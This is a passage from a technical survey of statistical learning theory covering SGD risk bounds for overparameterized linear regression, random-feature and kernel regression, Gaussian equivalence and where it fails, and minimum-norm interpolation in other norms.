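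Sₜ = T(Sₜ₋₁) + B₀.

This has the same form as the recursion for label noise, with B₀ in place of η²σ²Σ.

The R² condition is no longer enough, because it controls M only at the identity. That was sufficient for Cₜ, which lies below a small multiple of the identity. The sum Sₜ may have most of its size along the initial error, and bounding it by a multiple of the identity would throw that information away. The full condition gives

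M(Sₙ) ≼ α tr(ΣSₙ)Σ,

whatever the shape of Sₙ.

The trace tr(ΣSₙ) is the total excess risk of the n iterates when there is no label noise. The earlier bound on how much each noiseless step lowers tr(Bₜ) implies that this total is at most ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(η(2 − ηR²)). The published proof sharpens this by direction. If aᵢ is the component of w₀ − w* along the i-th eigenvector, then

M(Sₙ) ≼ (α/(η(1 − ηα tr(Σ)))) (Σᵢ aᵢ² min{1, 2ηnλᵢ}) Σ.

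The minimum matters when much of the initial error lies in directions that SGD barely explores in n steps.

Replacing M by this multiple of Σ again leaves a recursion that involves only the covariance. One part of its solution is the error of gradient descent on the expected loss. The other part comes from estimating the gradient with one random input at a time, and it has the same form as label noise, although the labels here are noiseless.

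### The upper and lower bounds

Theorem 2.1 in Zou and colleagues combines the two parts. Let k* be the number of eigenvalues with λₖ ≥ 1/(ηn), and define

- D = k*/n + nη² Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ²,
- G = (1/(ηn)²) Σ_{i≤k*} aᵢ²/λᵢ + Σ_{i>k*} λᵢaᵢ²,
- F = (1/(ηn)) Σ_{i≤k*} aᵢ² + Σ_{i>k*} λᵢaᵢ².

If η < 1/(α tr(Σ)), then

expected excess risk ≤ 4G + 4(σ² + 2αF)D/(1 − ηα tr(Σ)).

(The published constants are half as large because the paper puts a factor of 1/2 in the squared loss.)

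G is the order of the risk of gradient descent on the expected loss with averaged iterates. F is, up to a constant factor, the average excess risk of the individual iterates. In the theorem, random sampling therefore acts as extra label noise with variance 2αF. D measures how much of the noise reaches the output, and for fixed σ² > 0 the risk can go to zero only if D does.

The theorem's noise assumption is also weak. It requires

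E[(y − xᵀw*)² xxᵀ] ≼ σ²Σ,

so the noise may depend on the input, and the mean label need not be linear in x. The interpolation theorem of Bartlett and colleagues required a linear mean, and Tsigler and Bartlett required noise independent of the inputs.

For the lower bound, the noise must be Gaussian and independent of the input. If n ≥ 500 and η < 1/λ₁, then

expected excess risk ≥ G/50 + (σ²/25 + βF/500)D.

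Only the sampling term contains β. Since β = 0 is valid for every input distribution, the terms G/50 and σ²D/25 hold for any inputs with finite fourth moments, including random signs and one-hot vectors. For interpolation, the lower bounds on the variance needed independent coordinates.

At η = 1/(2α tr(Σ)), the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 200 in the gradient descent and label-noise terms. In the sampling term, they differ by a factor of 8,000α/β, which is 24,000 for Gaussian inputs in more than one dimension.

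### Worked example: a heavier fourth moment

Suppose λₖ = k⁻² for k = 1, 2, …, so tr(Σ) = π²/6 ≈ 1.645. Take n = 10,000, start SGD at zero, and let the kth true coefficient be 1/k. The usual step size is η = 1/(2α tr(Σ)), half the theorem's limit.

For Gaussian inputs, α = 3 gives η ≈ 0.101. The cutoff 1/(ηn) is then about 1/1,013, and k* = 31, since 31² = 961 is below 1,013 and 32² = 1,024 is above it. For a multivariate t with 5 degrees of freedom, α = 9, so the step size falls to 0.034, the cutoff rises to about 1/338, and k* drops to 18.

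The table gives the three terms of the upper bound, including its constants. The middle row uses Gaussian inputs with the smaller step size.

| α | η | k* | Gradient descent term | Sampling term | Label-noise term, divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.101 | 31 | 0.00016 | 0.00032 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 18 | 0.00084 | 0.00033 | 0.012 |
| 9 | 0.034 | 18 | 0.00084 | 0.0016 | 0.019 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the heavier fourth moment requires a smaller step size, which reduces the label-noise term by about 40% and makes the gradient descent term five times as large. The bound for α = 9 is the lower of the two whenever σ² is above about 0.14.

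The smaller step can also be used with Gaussian inputs, and the middle row is at least as good as the bottom row in every column, so these results don't mean that heavy tails help. At the same step size, raising α from 3 to 9 multiplies the sampling term by five and the label-noise term by 1.7.

### Is the step-size limit real?

The limit 1/(α tr(Σ)) is sufficient for the proof, but SGD can often tolerate larger steps. For Gaussian inputs, the recursion for the diagonal of Bₜ can be solved directly. When η < 1/λ₁, the expected risk stays bounded if

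Σᵢ ηλᵢ/(2(1 − ηλᵢ)) < 1.

For λₖ = k⁻² this allows any step up to 0.61, about three times the theorem's limit of 0.20.

Whether heavier tails really require smaller steps depends on their source. For the multivariate t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the tails come from a length factor shared by all coordinates, which triples the whole fourth-moment operator relative to the Gaussian case. The true step-size limit and the theorem's limit therefore both fall to exactly a third of their Gaussian values.

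With independent coordinates and identity covariance, the true step-size limit is 2/(p + κ − 1), where κ is the kurtosis of each coordinate. At p = 1,000, replacing Gaussian coordinates with Student t coordinates with 5 degrees of freedom lowers the true limit from 2/1,002 to 2/1,008, but lowers the theorem's limit from 1/3,000 to 1/9,000. Here α overstates the effect of heavier tails because it is determined by the worst single direction, while the stability of SGD depends on an average over many directions.

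### What the weaker condition costs

These bounds hold only in expectation. By Markov's inequality, the risk of a single run exceeds ten times the bound with probability at most 10%, and the theorem implies no stronger tail bound. By contrast, the interpolation theorems for sub-Gaussian inputs have failure probabilities that shrink exponentially in n.

The output w̄ also need not fit the training data. Suppose the inputs are nearly orthogonal with squared length close to tr(Σ), and the labels are pure noise. Each update then removes a fraction η tr(Σ) of the new sample's residual, which is less than 1/3 for Gaussian inputs under the theorem's step limit. Averaging with earlier iterates reverses part of this reduction. A short calculation shows that the training error of w̄ is at least 70% of the noise variance, or 84% at η = 1/(2α tr(Σ)).

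So the theorem isn't strictly about benign overfitting, if that means an exact fit to noisy labels. Zou and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a training error below the noise level together with a small excess risk. Their experiments with Gaussian inputs, p = 2,000 and σ² = 1 show three kinds of behaviour:

| Eigenvalues of Σ | Training error | Test performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i | Below the noise level | Poor |
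| 1/(i log² i) | Well below the noise level | Excess risk goes towards zero |
| 1/i² | SGD tends not to fit the training labels | Excess risk goes towards zero |

The middle row shows benign overfitting in the looser sense. In the last row, SGD predicts well without overfitting because the influence of the noisy labels fades.

### Comparison with interpolation and ridge regression

SGD works on many spectra where the minimum-norm interpolator fails. The SGD column of the table assumes that ‖w₀ − w*‖ stays bounded and that η is a constant fraction of the step-size limit. The interpolator column gives the order of the interpolator's variance for independent sub-Gaussian components.

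| Eigenvalues | SGD excess risk, at most of order | Interpolator variance |
|---|---|---|
| nʳ equal to n⁻ʳ, and the other p − nʳ equal to 1/(p − nʳ), with p = n^q and r < 1 < q | n^(r−1) + n^(1−q) | The same |
| k^(−1−r), with r > 0 | n^(−r/(1+r)) | Does not vanish |
| 1/(k log^s(k + 1)), with s > 1 | (log n)^(−s) | 1/log n |
| e^(−k) | (log n)/n | Does not vanish |

In the worked example with Gaussian inputs, the bound on SGD's label-noise error is 3.4% of σ². For the same spectrum, Cheng and Montanari's formulas give a variance of about 100% of σ² for the interpolator at any large n.

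The difference comes from regularization. In the bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett, ridge regression with penalty λ on XXᵀ has a variance of order

k/n + n Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²/(λ + Sₖ)²,

where Sₖ is the total variance of the weak directions. D has the same form with 1/η in place of λ + Sₖ. The interpolator has no explicit penalty, so it has only Sₖ to rely on, and Sₖ is tiny when the eigenvalues decay fast. In the example, Sₖ is about 0.03 at k = 31, while 1/η is about 9.9. The step limit keeps 1/η above α tr(Σ), so SGD within that limit always has the stronger effective penalty, and a larger α makes the penalty stronger still.

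Zou and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations with p = 200 and σ² = 1, over six combinations of spectrum and true coefficients. They tuned the step size and the ridge penalty for each problem. SGD performed about as well as ridge regression, and on some of the problems it clearly beat the interpolator. They describe the experiments as Gaussian least-squares problems, so the simulations test the dependence on the spectrum but not the claim that four moments suffice.

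### Returning the last iterate

Practitioners usually shrink the step size during training and keep the final coefficients instead of an average. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022) analysed this version under the same fourth-moment condition in *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize*. The step size stays at η₀ for the first s steps and then halves every K steps, where K = (n − s)/log₂(n − s).

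The harder part is again the starting point. For an averaged output it was enough to bound the sum of the Bₜ, but the last iterate needs a bound on one Bₜ that goes to zero. The proof uses the inequality (1 − ηλ)ᵗλ ≤ 1/(ηt), which limits how much of an earlier sampling error survives t steps later. Adding up these contributions produces the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, and hence a logarithm in the step limit:

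η₀ < 1/(3α tr(Σ) log₂(s + K)).

For n = 10,000 and s = 5,000, this is about 37 times smaller than the limit for averaged SGD.

The resulting rates are worse by at most powers of log n. For eigenvalues k⁻², both methods have a risk of the same order, n^(−1/2). For exponentially decaying eigenvalues, the bound rises from (log n)/n to (log n)²/n.

Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the label-noise term of the upper bound up to a constant. The bounds do not match for the term that depends on the starting point, because the lower bound omits sampling error from the strong directions and the upper bound has an extra logarithm, which they suspect is an artefact of the proof.

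The bounds are still sharp enough to compare step-size schedules on individual problems. If the initial error isn't too large relative to the label noise, halving the step size at regular intervals gives a risk at most a constant factor larger than letting it decay as a power of the iteration number. Earlier work had shown this only for the worst problem in a class.

### Adding momentum

Momentum methods reuse part of the previous update, which speeds up optimisation when some directions have very small eigenvalues. *Risk Bounds of Accelerated SGD for Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) bounds the risk of SGD with Nesterov momentum, again assuming only the fourth-moment condition on the inputs.

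The method has a short step δ and a long step γ ≥ δ. For a chosen integer m, the analysis requires

- δ ≤ 1/(2α tr(Σ)),
- γ ≤ 1/(2α Σ_{i>m} λᵢ).

The second limit leaves out the m largest eigenvalues, so γ can be much larger than δ when the spectrum decays quickly. Both limits are proportional to 1/α.

With momentum, the label-noise bound in direction i is of order min{1/n, nγ²λᵢ²}, compared with min{1/n, nδ²λᵢ²} for plain SGD, so momentum never improves this bound. Momentum reduces the initial error faster than plain SGD in directions with small eigenvalues and more slowly in those with large ones. It therefore helps when the noise is low and the initial error lies mostly in the small-eigenvalue directions.

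Simulations with Gaussian inputs in 2,000 dimensions, eigenvalues i⁻² and noise variance 0.01 are consistent with this. Momentum does worse than plain SGD when the initial error lies along the first eigenvector, about the same when it lies along the second, and better when it lies along the twentieth.

The proof is harder than for plain SGD because the second-moment matrix of the error does not shrink steadily. Li and colleagues instead compute powers of a 2 × 2 matrix for each eigenvalue. As before, the fourth moments enter as noise that sampling adds at each step.

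### Averaging only the later iterates

An average over the whole run includes the early iterates, which are still close to the starting point. Tail averaging discards the first s iterates and averages the next N. Zou and colleagues showed that this multiplies the initial error in direction i by (1 − ηλᵢ)ˢ in the gradient descent term, so the error shrinks exponentially with s in directions where λᵢ is large. Their upper and lower bounds on the sampling term didn't match, and they conjectured that the upper bound was too high.

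Zhao and colleagues found in November 2026 that the 2021 upper and lower bounds were both loose. An initial error in a strong direction creates sampling error in every direction during the first few steps. The upper bound ignored that the sampling error in strong directions mostly decays before averaging begins, and the lower bound left out the sampling error in weak directions, which hardly decays.

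Their two-dimensional example has Gaussian inputs, no label noise, and eigenvalues 1 and 1/(4ηN). The initial error is entirely in the first direction, and s = N. For η = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the old lower bound is about 10⁻⁹⁷. The true risk is at least about 10⁻⁸, because some of the error has moved from the first direction to the second.

The new upper and lower bounds match up to constants, but the constants also depend on a feedback coefficient χ, which must stay below 1. This coefficient measures how strongly sampling error at one step generates more sampling error later. The earlier one-dimensional example with equal α and β showed that some condition of this kind is unavoidable.

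There are two ways to guarantee χ ≤ 1/2. For any spectrum, it is enough that

η ≤ min{1/(2λ₁), 1/√(8α(s + N − 2) tr(Σ²))}.

This limit on the step size shrinks only as 1/√α, but it also shrinks as the run gets longer. With eigenvalues k⁻² and about 10,000 steps, it is 0.002 for Gaussian inputs, one hundredth of the limit in the 2021 theorem. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, a fixed step size works for runs of any length. The limit on that step size is again proportional to 1/α in the heavy-tailed case, and it contains an unspecified constant that depends on the spectrum.

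With no burn-in, the new theorems recover the 2021 bounds and extend the lower bound from n ≥ 500 to n ≥ 2.

### Scaling laws and the return to Gaussian inputs

Scaling laws describe how test error falls as a power of the number of samples, the size of the model or the amount of computation. Linear regression trained by SGD is a common model for deriving them, and much recent work has gone back to assuming Gaussian inputs.

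Chen, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression*, give the clearest reason. They say that Gaussian features isolate the effect of the spectrum and provide exact moment identities, and they note that related analyses work under broader moment conditions. In their model, the learner sees m random linear combinations of the features, the eigenvalues decay like i^(−a), and the signal's variance in direction i decays like i^(−b), with 1 < b < a + 1. For one pass with a batch size of 1 and a step size that warms up, stays at η and then decays, the excess risk is of order

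m^(1−b) + (ηn)^((1−b)/a) + ((log n)/n) min{m, (ηn/log n)^(1/a)}.

The three terms measure, in order, the information lost by using only m combinations, the remaining effect of the starting point, and the effect of label noise. For a = 2 and large m, the last term matches σ²D in the worked example up to logarithmic factors.

The upper bound for one pass of SGD probably holds without Gaussian inputs. Every projection of the m feature combinations is also a projection of x, so the combinations satisfy the fourth-moment condition with the same α. The part of the signal they don't capture acts as input-dependent noise, which the condition also bounds, with an extra factor of α.

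The Gaussian assumption matters more when SGD passes over the data several times. The iterates then depend on the sample covariance, so its eigenvalues matter again, and the simple recursion for Bₜ and Cₜ no longer holds. Chen and colleagues use the Gaussian power-law model to control the largest input in the sample, among other quantities. They still have to assume separately that η times the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance stays below 1. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) also studies several passes and describes its Gaussian design as a standard assumption.

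A change in the model can also be a reason for stronger data assumptions. *Scaling Law for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Quadratically Parameterized Linear Regression* (2025) studies predictions that are quadratic in the trained parameters, so the error no longer follows a linear recursion. It assumes independent Gaussian coordinates but suggests that weakly correlated inputs satisfying some regularity condition might be enough.

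The fourth-moment condition is still used to analyze one-pass SGD. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) fits a model to one dataset by ridge regression, then fine-tunes it on another with one pass of SGD. The SGD result also assumes a fourth-moment condition on the second dataset's inputs. In the regime the paper considers, the last SGD iterate attains the same power of the sample size as optimally tuned ridge regression, which is the best power any method can achieve.

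## Random features and kernels: from the sphere to hypercontractivity

Neural networks apply nonlinear functions to their inputs, and the resulting features have strongly dependent coordinates even when the inputs are Gaussian. Random-feature regression is the simplest model with this property. It draws p weight vectors w₁, …, wₚ at random, leaves them untrained, and turns an input z with d coordinates into the features

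xⱼ = φ(wⱼᵀz), for j = 1, …, p.

In matrix form, x = φ(Wz), where z is the raw input, W has rows wⱼ, and the activation function φ acts on each coordinate separately. The input z need not be whitened. The method then fits a linear regression of y on x, which amounts to training only the output layer of a two-layer neural network.

For fixed d, the method approaches kernel regression as p grows. The kernel K(z, z′) is the average of φ(wᵀz)φ(wᵀz′) over the random weights.

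### Inputs on the sphere

Mei and Montanari (2019) derived the full double-descent curve for this model in *The generalization error of random features regression*. They drew z uniformly from the sphere of radius √d and the weights uniformly from a sphere, and let n, p and d grow in proportion.

On the sphere, all inputs have the same length and the weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so K(z, z′) depends only on the inner product of z and z′. The eigenfunctions of any such kernel are the spherical harmonics, a family of orthogonal polynomials on the sphere, and all harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue. The activation changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenfunctions. With Gaussian inputs, the kernel also depends on the lengths of z and z′, so its eigenfunctions and eigenvalues no longer separate cleanly by degree.

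There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! harmonics of degree ℓ. When n and p are proportional to d, the regression can learn at most the constant and linear parts of a function. The proof therefore splits the activation into three parts, whose sizes are

μ₀ = E[φ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gφ(G)], μ⋆² = E[φ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²,

where G is a standard normal variable. For the ReLU activation, max(t, 0), μ₁² is 1/4 and μ⋆² is about 0.091.

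Spherical inputs complicate the random-matrix part of Mei and Montanari's proof. They remove one feature at a time and split every input into its component along that feature's weight vector and the rest. These two pieces are independent for a Gaussian vector but dependent on the sphere, because the total length is fixed. Mei and Montanari therefore replace the spherical vectors with Gaussian ones at this step and show that the limit stays the same.

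### A peak in the bias as well as the variance

The labels are y = βᵀz + f(z) + ε, where f is a random nonlinear function with variance F² and the noise ε has variance σ² and a finite fourth moment. For any fixed ridge penalty, the risk converges to an explicit limit. If the penalty then goes to zero, this limit becomes a curve with a peak at p = n. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator converges to the same curve, but proving it would require exchanging the two limits.

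The table lists the values of their formula for ReLU features with n = 3d and f = 0. For comparison, it also lists the limits for a linear model whose features have independent entries and identity covariance.

| p/n | Bias/‖β‖², random features | Bias/‖β‖², linear model | Variance/σ², random features | Variance/σ², linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.09 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
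| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| ∞ | 0.028 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |

Unlike in the linear model, the bias diverges at p = n along with the variance. Mei and Montanari prove that both fall steadily beyond that point.

The bias diverges because p random features can't represent a linear function of z exactly. The part they miss acts like label noise, which the interpolator amplifies near the threshold, so the peak appears even with noiseless labels. Simulations at n = 3d confirm this. Adding features shrinks the missed part, and in the examples that Mei and Montanari plot, the widest models have the lowest test error. Belkin and colleagues had to leave relevant features out of their linear model to get a second descent that ended below the first.

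The nonlinear function f also acts like label noise. It raises the effective noise variance from σ² to σ² + F² and adds F² to the risk because the model never learns f. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, the test error was nearly the same whether the labels contained noise of variance 0.5 or a quadratic term of variance 0.5.

For very wide models, the formulas also show when interpolation is the best choice. If Z is the matrix of raw inputs, the kernel matrix is then approximately

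μ₀²11ᵀ + μ₁²ZZᵀ/d + μ⋆²I,

where 1 is the all-ones vector. The nonlinear part of the activation thus supplies a ridge penalty of its own. Mei and Montanari find a critical signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/(σ² + F²) above which any additional penalty increases the error. Their expression for it looks complicated and involves n/d, but it simplifies to μ₁²/μ⋆², which is about 2.75 for ReLU whatever n/d is.

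A direct argument gives the same value. Ridge regression does best when the ratio of penalty to signal strength in the kernel matches the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. The built-in ratio is μ⋆²/μ₁², so if the labels are cleaner than that, the model already has too much regularisation. (The formal proposition prints the two cases the wrong way round; the paper's text and plots have them right.)

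### Gaussian features with the same covariance

The features φ(Wz) don't fit the independent-component model even if z is Gaussian, because all p of them are functions of the same d numbers. For example, if φ is quadratic, the first 2d features generally determine z up to its sign, and so determine every other feature.

Theorem 8 of Hastie and colleagues shows that this dependence can stop mattering in the limit. It assumes that

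- z has independent standard normal coordinates,
- W has independent normal entries with variance 1/d,
- φ grows no faster than a polynomial,
- E[φ(G)] = 0, E[Gφ(G)] = 0 and E[φ(G)²] = 1.

The labels are linear in the features, y = xᵀβ + ε, and β has a random direction. As n, p and d grow in proportion with p > n, the variance and the average bias tend to the same limits as for features with independent entries and identity covariance. As in Mei and Montanari's theorem, the ridge penalty goes to zero only after the dimensions go to infinity.

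The conditions on φ make the feature covariance close to the identity. For weight vectors of unit length, the covariance of two different features is a power series in the inner product wᵢᵀwⱼ, and this inner product is typically of order 1/√d. The conditions remove the constant and linear terms of the series, so the covariance is of order 1/d. Hastie and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with n = 200 and d between 100 and 400, using a centred and rescaled absolute value as the activation. The simulated variance depended on p/n but not on d.

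ReLU violates the condition E[Gφ(G)] = 0, and its features have a more structured covariance. Mei and Montanari give a Gaussian model for this case too. They replace the j-th feature with

uⱼ = μ₀ + μ₁wⱼᵀz + μ⋆gⱼ,

where z is now Gaussian and the gⱼ are independent standard normal variables. For a linear target, the regression on u has the same limiting risk as the regression on the original features. The variables gⱼ stand in for the nonlinear parts of the features, which are uncorrelated up to terms of order 1/d.

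This replacement is an instance of Gaussian equivalence, the principle that replacing the features and the quantity that determines the label with a single Gaussian vector of the same mean and covariance doesn't change the training or test error in the limit. Two papers proved this form of universality for losses other than squared error.

*Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2022) assumes Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian weights, a smooth odd activation and a convex loss, with n, p and d growing in proportion. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2022) places its condition directly on the feature vector x, which must be sub-Gaussian and have approximately Gaussian projections xᵀa, uniformly over the coefficient vectors a that the fit is allowed to choose. The coordinates of x may be dependent. The allowed set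 must exclude vectors a that put most of their weight on a few features, since a single feature φ(wⱼᵀz) is usually far from Gaussian. Montanari and Saeed verify the condition for some random-feature and neural tangent models.

### Hypercontractivity in place of the sphere

When n is proportional to d, random features learn only linear functions. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) study larger samples and other input distributions in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. They replace the assumption that inputs lie on the sphere with conditions on the kernel.

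Let ψ₁, ψ₂, … be the kernel's eigenfunctions, scaled so that E[ψⱼ(z)²] = 1, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues. Kernel regression without a penalty is minimum-norm linear regression on the features √λⱼ ψⱼ(z), whose second-moment matrix is diagonal with entries λⱼ. Mei and colleagues point out that the theorems of Bartlett and colleagues and of Tsigler and Bartlett don't apply because they require sub-Gaussian features.

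When p is much larger than n, the main conditions on the inputs are as follows, where Sₘ is the sum of the eigenvalues after the first m.

- **Hypercontractivity.** For every integer q there is a constant C, independent of d, such that E[f(z)^(2q)] ≤ C (E[f(z)²])^q for every linear combination f of the leading eigenfunctions.
- **An eigenvalue gap.** For some m, the sample size n is much larger than Sₘ/λₘ and much smaller than Sₘ/λₘ₊₁.
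- **Concentration of the diagonal.** The sum of λⱼψⱼ(zᵢ)² over j > m is nearly the same for every training input zᵢ.

The eigenfunctions on the weight side must satisfy similar conditions, and the eigenvalues must not decay too quickly.

Each condition has a counterpart in linear regression. A bound on the kurtosis of every projection is the case q = 2 of hypercontractivity. The quantity Sₘ/λₘ₊₁ is the effective rank rₘ, so the gap marks a clear cutoff between strong and weak directions. The diagonal sum, which is constant on the sphere, is the squared length of an input's weak part. Tsigler and Bartlett also needed this squared length to be comparable across the sample.

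The proof uses hypercontractivity to show that the sample covariance of the m leading eigenfunctions is close to the identity. As in linear regression, the weak directions act as a ridge penalty. The regression then recovers the projection of the target onto the first m eigenfunctions almost perfectly and almost nothing of the rest. This holds for a range of ridge penalties that includes zero, so the interpolator's fit to the label noise has a vanishing effect on the risk. No other kernel method does better in the limit.

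For inputs uniform on the sphere or made of random signs, the eigenvalues come in groups, one for each polynomial degree. If n lies well between d^s and d^(s+1), and p is much larger than n, the model learns the part of the target of degree at most s. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with d = 50 and a target whose variance is 40% linear, 40% quadratic, 10% cubic and 10% quartic. The predicted risk, as a fraction of the target's variance, is

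- 60% for n between 50 and 2,500,
- 20% for n between 2,500 and 125,000,
- 10% for n between 125,000 and 6.25 million,
- zero beyond that.

These are limiting values for n well inside each range. The experiment uses a shifted ReLU activation, max(t − 0.5, 0). Plain ReLU has no components of odd degree above one, so it could not fit the cubic part.

The theorem requires n and p to differ by a factor that grows with d, so it doesn't cover the double-descent peak near p = n. The simulations do show a peak there, and they look symmetric in n and p, which is consistent with the theorem's prediction that the smaller of the two determines the error.

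### A check with random signs

For polynomials of degree ℓ in random signs, a classical inequality gives

E[f⁴] ≤ 9^ℓ (E[f²])²,

in any dimension. The same bound holds on the sphere. Consider the degree-2 polynomial f that adds up the products zᵢzⱼ over all M = d(d − 1)/2 pairs. Different products are uncorrelated, so E[f²] = M.

The fourth moment counts the ordered choices of four pairs whose product is always 1. In 3M² − 2M of them, the pairs match up two by two. The others are four-cycles such as z₁z₂ · z₂z₃ · z₃z₄ · z₄z₁, in which every sign appears twice. Each set of four signs gives three cycles, and each cycle can appear in 24 orders, so

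E[f⁴] = 3M² − 2M + 72·C(d, 4),

where C(d, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the d signs. For d = 3 there are no four-cycles and the kurtosis is 21/9, or about 2.3. It is 14.5 for d = 100 and tends to 15, well within the bound of 81. If the M products were independent signs, the kurtosis would stay below 3. The four-cycles account for the rest.

The analogous polynomial of degree ℓ adds up all products of ℓ distinct signs. Its kurtosis in high dimension grows quickly with ℓ:

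| Degree ℓ | Limiting kurtosis | Bound 9^ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 81 |
| 3 | 93 | 729 |
| 4 | 639 | 6,561 |

The ratio of successive values approaches 9, so no bound with a smaller base can hold. Hypercontractivity is therefore useful only when the leading eigenfunctions have bounded degree. In high dimension this is a mild restriction, since polynomials of degree 2 already provide about d²/2 features. When the input is a single random angle, producing many features requires high frequencies, and the kurtosis of the trigonometric features described earlier grows in proportion to p.

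### Bounds and formulas for general kernels

Later work drops the assumption of an eigenvalue gap. Mei and colleagues had already dropped it for kernel regression, which is the limit of infinitely many features. In that limit, the fitted function is close to the one ridge regression would give on the whole population with a larger penalty.

*Generalization in kernel regression under realistic assumptions*, a 2024 paper by Barzilai and Shamir, makes much weaker assumptions about the eigenfunctions. Roughly, the sum of squared leading eigenfunctions at an input, and the corresponding weighted sums over the remaining ones, must stay within constant factors of their averages. The eigenfunctions need not be independent or sub-Gaussian. The paper proves an upper bound on the excess risk rather than an exact curve. For common kernels, the bound implies benign overfitting when the input dimension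 is high. In a fixed dimension, the bound on the interpolator's risk stays nearly constant as n grows instead of going to zero.

Two other papers from 2024 keep the exact formulas. Misiakiewicz and Saeed, in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, extend the approach of Cheng and Montanari to kernels whose eigenfunctions satisfy certain concentration properties. They show, with explicit error bounds at finite n, that the test error is close to a formula that depends only on the eigenvalues, the noise level, and how the target is spread over the eigenfunctions. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, by Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, does the same for random features with a ridge penalty. Its error bounds are multiplicative and don't depend on the dimension of the feature map, which may be infinite. It too assumes a concentration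 property, but the formula also matched experiments on real data that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

The known failures involve larger samples, inputs drawn from mixtures, and trained weights.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study Gaussian inputs with n and p proportional to d². They compare labels given by a polynomial with random coefficients to single-index labels, which depend on the input only through one projection uᵀz. The Gaussian model makes identical predictions for both. Their simulations, with ReLU features, d = 50 and n = 1,250, combine two training losses (squared and hinge) with two measures of test error (squared error and the misclassification rate).

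| Training loss | Test error | Random polynomial | Single-index label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Gaussian prediction correct | Correct |
| Squared | Misclassification | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Squared | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Misclassification | Correct | Wrong |

At this sample size the model can learn quadratic functions. If the target is a random quadratic polynomial, the fitted score is a sum of many small contributions and is approximately Gaussian. If the target is the single square ((uᵀz)² − 1)/√2, the score contains a multiple of that square, which stays skewed no matter how large d is.

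A simplified case shows why squared error doesn't reflect the difference. Suppose the score equals the target plus an independent Gaussian error, and the target and the error each have variance 1. The squared error is then 1 whatever the target's distribution. But if the label is the target's sign, the misclassification rate is 25% for a Gaussian target and about 29% for the skewed one.

Wen and colleagues correct the Gaussian model by keeping the low-dimensional projection that determines the label and making only the rest of the features Gaussian. They prove that this conditional model gives the right training and test errors for a large class of losses and targets when n and p are proportional to d². The double-descent curves for squared error are unaffected, because the original Gaussian model remains correct when the training and test losses are both squared.

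Gaussian equivalence can fail for mixtures of inputs, even for squared error. Suppose z = √τ g, where g is uniform on the sphere and τ is an independent random factor with mean 1. ReLU satisfies φ(√τ t) = √τ φ(t), so every feature is multiplied by √τ. If the target is linear in z, dividing each training equation by √τᵢ, as for elliptical data, shows that the minimum-norm interpolator has the same expected bias as on the sphere and exactly E[1/τ] times the expected variance. If τ is 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability, the variance rises by a third, although the second moments of the features haven't changed.

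For clusters with different centres, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, derive exact errors for linear models on mixtures of Gaussians. They find that whether a single Gaussian gives the correct error depends on how the target direction lines up with the cluster means and covariances. Wen and colleagues note that a Gaussian mixture is equivalent to a single Gaussian when the labels are random.

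Training the weights changes the features. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-layer network whose first layer takes one gradient step before the output layer is fit by ridge regression. After a small step, the Gaussian model still predicts the test error, and the network can learn only the linear part of the target. When the step size grows like the square root of the width, the weights align with the target direction. For some single-index targets, the network then learns nonlinear structure, and its error drops below the lowest value the Gaussian model allows.

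## Interpolation in other norms, where a Gaussian result can fail for sub-Gaussian data

For most norms other than the Euclidean one, the minimum-norm interpolator has no explicit formula. These norms matter because the training method determines which interpolator we get. Gradient descent finds the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, but Barzilai and Shamir point out that the popular Adam optimiser can instead favour the smallest ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute coefficient. Statisticians who expect most coefficients to be zero minimise the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute coefficients. All three belong to the family

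‖b‖_q = (|b₁|^q + … + |bₚ|^q)^(1/q),

with q = 2, q = ∞ and q = 1.

Most results for non-Euclidean norms assume Gaussian inputs. They largely extend to sub-Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates when q is above 1, but not in general when q = 1.

### A Gaussian theorem for any norm

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) bounds the test error of every interpolator whose norm is at most B, and then bounds the smallest norm an interpolator can have.

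For an interpolator b, let h = Σ^(1/2)(b − β), so that ‖h‖² is the excess risk. Fitting the labels exactly means that Zh = ε, where Z is the matrix of whitened inputs. The Gaussian min–max theorem lets us replace Z with two independent standard Gaussian vectors, G in ℝⁿ and H in ℝᵖ, when we look for the largest possible ‖h‖². The constraint Zh = ε becomes

‖ ‖h‖G − ε ‖ ≤ Hᵀh.

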